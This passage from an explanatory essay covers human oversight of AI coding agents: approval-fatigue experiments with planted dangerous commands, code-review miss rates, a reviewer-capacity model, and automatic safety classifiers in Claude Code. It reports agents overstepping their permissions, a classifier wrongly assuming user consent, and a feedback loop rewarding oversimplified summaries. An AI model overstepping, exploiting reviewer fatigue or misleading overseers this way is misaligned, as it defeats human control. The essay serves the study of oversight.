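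Most interruptions had little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had enough help to continue alone.

Watching and interrupting may well be better than approving each step when an agent is gradually heading in the wrong direction, because the person can see where the work is going and a few minutes' delay usually does little harm. But an interruption will often come too late to stop a single destructive command. Only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' systems appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. Experienced users could therefore be getting better at catching slow mistakes and worse at catching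 sudden ones. The usage data don't include a miss rate for either, so they aren't enough to tell whether this is happening.

### Experiments with planted errors

To measure how often people miss a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. This seeded failure put nothing at risk because the command could not run.

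Each tester saw one dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would predict this decline, but the comparison is between different people, and those who got that far may have been quicker to click from the start.

Testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session, so fatigue within the session can explain only the rise from there to 95%. Something else was already stopping most of them from reading or objecting. They may have brought the habit from their own work, or assumed, as some drivers did on Volvo's test track, that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. People working on their own code might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make an automatic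 check the default.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing finished code instead of approving commands. Thirty-six participants each used an agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that an automatic check detected, and in two it had a fault that the check didn't detect. The researchers warned participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

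Participants fixed 28 of the 71 undetected faults for which there was a usable result, so they missed about 61%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking supervisors whether they are sure would be a poor safeguard. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

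A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. This resembles the short-lived loss of trust that earlier researchers found after a machine malfunctions. But the 11 tasks came from only six people. Some faults were also much harder to find than others, although the difference remained when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

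Participants also caught more of the undetected faults in the second half (51%) than in the first (28%), after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Feedback may have helped, as it did in some vigilance experiments, but practice may have helped too.

Two-thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained a fault, so the agent was far worse than one most developers would keep using. People missed most of the hidden faults even though faults were common. The experiment didn't measure how much worse they would do if faults were rare.

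There is also a little evidence from real work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that in three X-ray experiments run by a team of AI agents with a human colleague, the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. The agents corrected many errors themselves, so the other 74% to 88% were not all errors that the human missed. The human was most useful for judging whether the results made scientific sense, often by looking at graphs.

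### A model of a tiring reviewer

If people catch less as requests pile up, sending them every action may be less safe than sending them only some. Turan (2026) builds a simple model of this idea in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the model, a program called a guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, *C* reviews. After that, each further review lowers their chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. For review number ℓ, the chance is:

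r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Turan applied this to 125 possible actions by a coding agent, chosen to include many hard cases. Sending too few to the reviewer let dangerous actions run unchecked, while sending too many tired the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through | If the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
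| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The benefit depends on how well the guard can tell dangerous actions from safe ones. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. A reviewer who sees all 100 in random order misses about 4.4 of the dangerous ones. If a good guard sends the reviewer 40 requests, including nine of the ten dangerous ones, about 1.5 dangerous requests get through in total. If the guard picks 40 at random, about 6.2 get through, which is worse than sending everything. Even a tired reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so holding requests back helps only if most of them are safe.

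The model uses no human data. Turan assumed the shape of the reviewer's decline and says that the result follows from that assumption. Anthropic's later experiment supports the general direction, since testers caught less after many requests. It also suggests that fresh reviewers catch far less than they do in the model, where they catch everything. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early on. At that rate, a reviewer would miss seven or eight of the nine dangerous requests that the good guard sent. Sending fewer requests would then help little unless it also made people read them.

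The model also accounts for reviewers being overloaded, but not for dangerous actions being rare. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous, and the model's reviewer would tire just as fast if only one were. A real reviewer who hardly ever sees a dangerous request might miss one as early as the third review of the day.

It is also not always clear which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer judged 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one judged 87 safe. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, but their disagreement points to a real difficulty in judging what an agent does. A collision is clear evidence that a car has failed, but two competent developers may disagree about whether an agent should install software without asking.

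### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's users have to get their own work done while judging a long stream of plans, commands and results, so they take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work itself. Bainbridge worried that factory operators would lose their skills this way, and the paper extends that worry to people who may be supervising an agent in a field they never learned properly.

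They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate later agents. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce confident, oversimplified summaries, even if nobody intends it, and careful review would become harder still.

The evidence for approval fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. Much of the evidence for lost skill is self-reported or comes from studies of people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervised an AI. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't measure it.

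They group their remedies under six headings:

- deliberate friction, such as making users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- better choice of decisions, so that people approve a whole batch of related changes or only the actions that need human judgement
- monitoring of the supervisor, including planted errors and checks on whether review times are falling
- training, including regular practice at doing the work without AI
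- breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks
- roles and incentives that reward careful review instead of output

Some of these measures conflict. Friction makes each request take longer, so adding it to hundreds of requests a day would worsen overload. It makes more sense once someone has cut the requests to a few important ones. Many developers also work alone and have nobody to rotate with or hand the review to. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that stop them relying too much on AI.

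One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that an agent asks for authority to act, whereas a search engine returns something to read, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's data on interruptions partly support the objection, since people change how they supervise as they gain experience. But nobody has shown that this change helps them catch more dangerous actions.

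Tools that make code changes easier to inspect might help supervisors, but they may not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes were less likely to let through four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. However, careful people may simply be more likely to use such tools. Mitchell and colleagues think tools are necessary but can't make up for tiredness or lack of expertise.

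The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with human wishes that they no longer need close supervision. Even if they do, people have to supervise them until then, and each improvement makes the remaining failures rarer.

### From approving every action to approving a few

Once an agent takes hundreds of steps, nobody can properly approve each one. A common alternative is *graduated autonomy*, in which people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible each action is, and the approval requirements loosen as the agent proves reliable.

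The first part fits the evidence well because it saves attention for the requests that most need it. The second part has the same weakness as supervising a test car less closely because interventions have fallen. Loosening the rules should instead depend on later review of what the agent did, or on planted errors that show how closely people were checking.

Anthropic has advised governments not to require human approval of every action an agent takes, which it says would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents and so gains from lighter rules, but its own experiment suggests that approving each action catches little, though it doesn't show that watching an agent and interrupting it would catch more.

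Anthropic has moved much of the checking to software, as Uber did when it left Volvo's automatic brakes on. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. The reviewing model blocked 89% of the commands shown to the 1,053 testers, and its performance did not decline over a session.

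The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the automatic check allowed and about 15% of those it blocked, so some commands seem to have been hard for both to catch.

The automatic check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 actions by agents that had overstepped inside Anthropic, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 8% to 30%. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

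If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A user who has watched little of the session then has to work out what went wrong. Bainbridge worried about this situation, though here the user has time to read before answering.

### Which findings carry over

Researchers have tested only some of the findings from driving and the laboratory on people who supervise agents.

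| Earlier finding | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|
| People catch less as a session goes on | Supported by Anthropic's experiment, though it compared different people |
| A failure makes people more alert for a while | Some support from Dissanayake and colleagues, in a very small comparison |
| People can look at a failure and still miss it | Supported for faults in code |
| Competing tasks weaken monitoring | Developers report divided attention, but these studies did not measure its effect on misses |
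| People check less after weeks of use | Automatic approval rises with experience, but the effect on misses is unknown |
| People miss more when failures are rarer | Assumed |
| Breaks, rotation and practice with failures help | Assumed |
| A better system can be more dangerous to supervise | Assumed |

The last row is Koopman and Osyk's valley of degraded supervision. To look for it, researchers could give groups of developers better and worse versions of an agent for several weeks, plant one dangerous request in each person's work, and compare the miss rates. Each group would need several hundred people, but Anthropic has already tested more than a thousand people. The experiment would be much safer than its equivalent on the road because the planted command never has to run.
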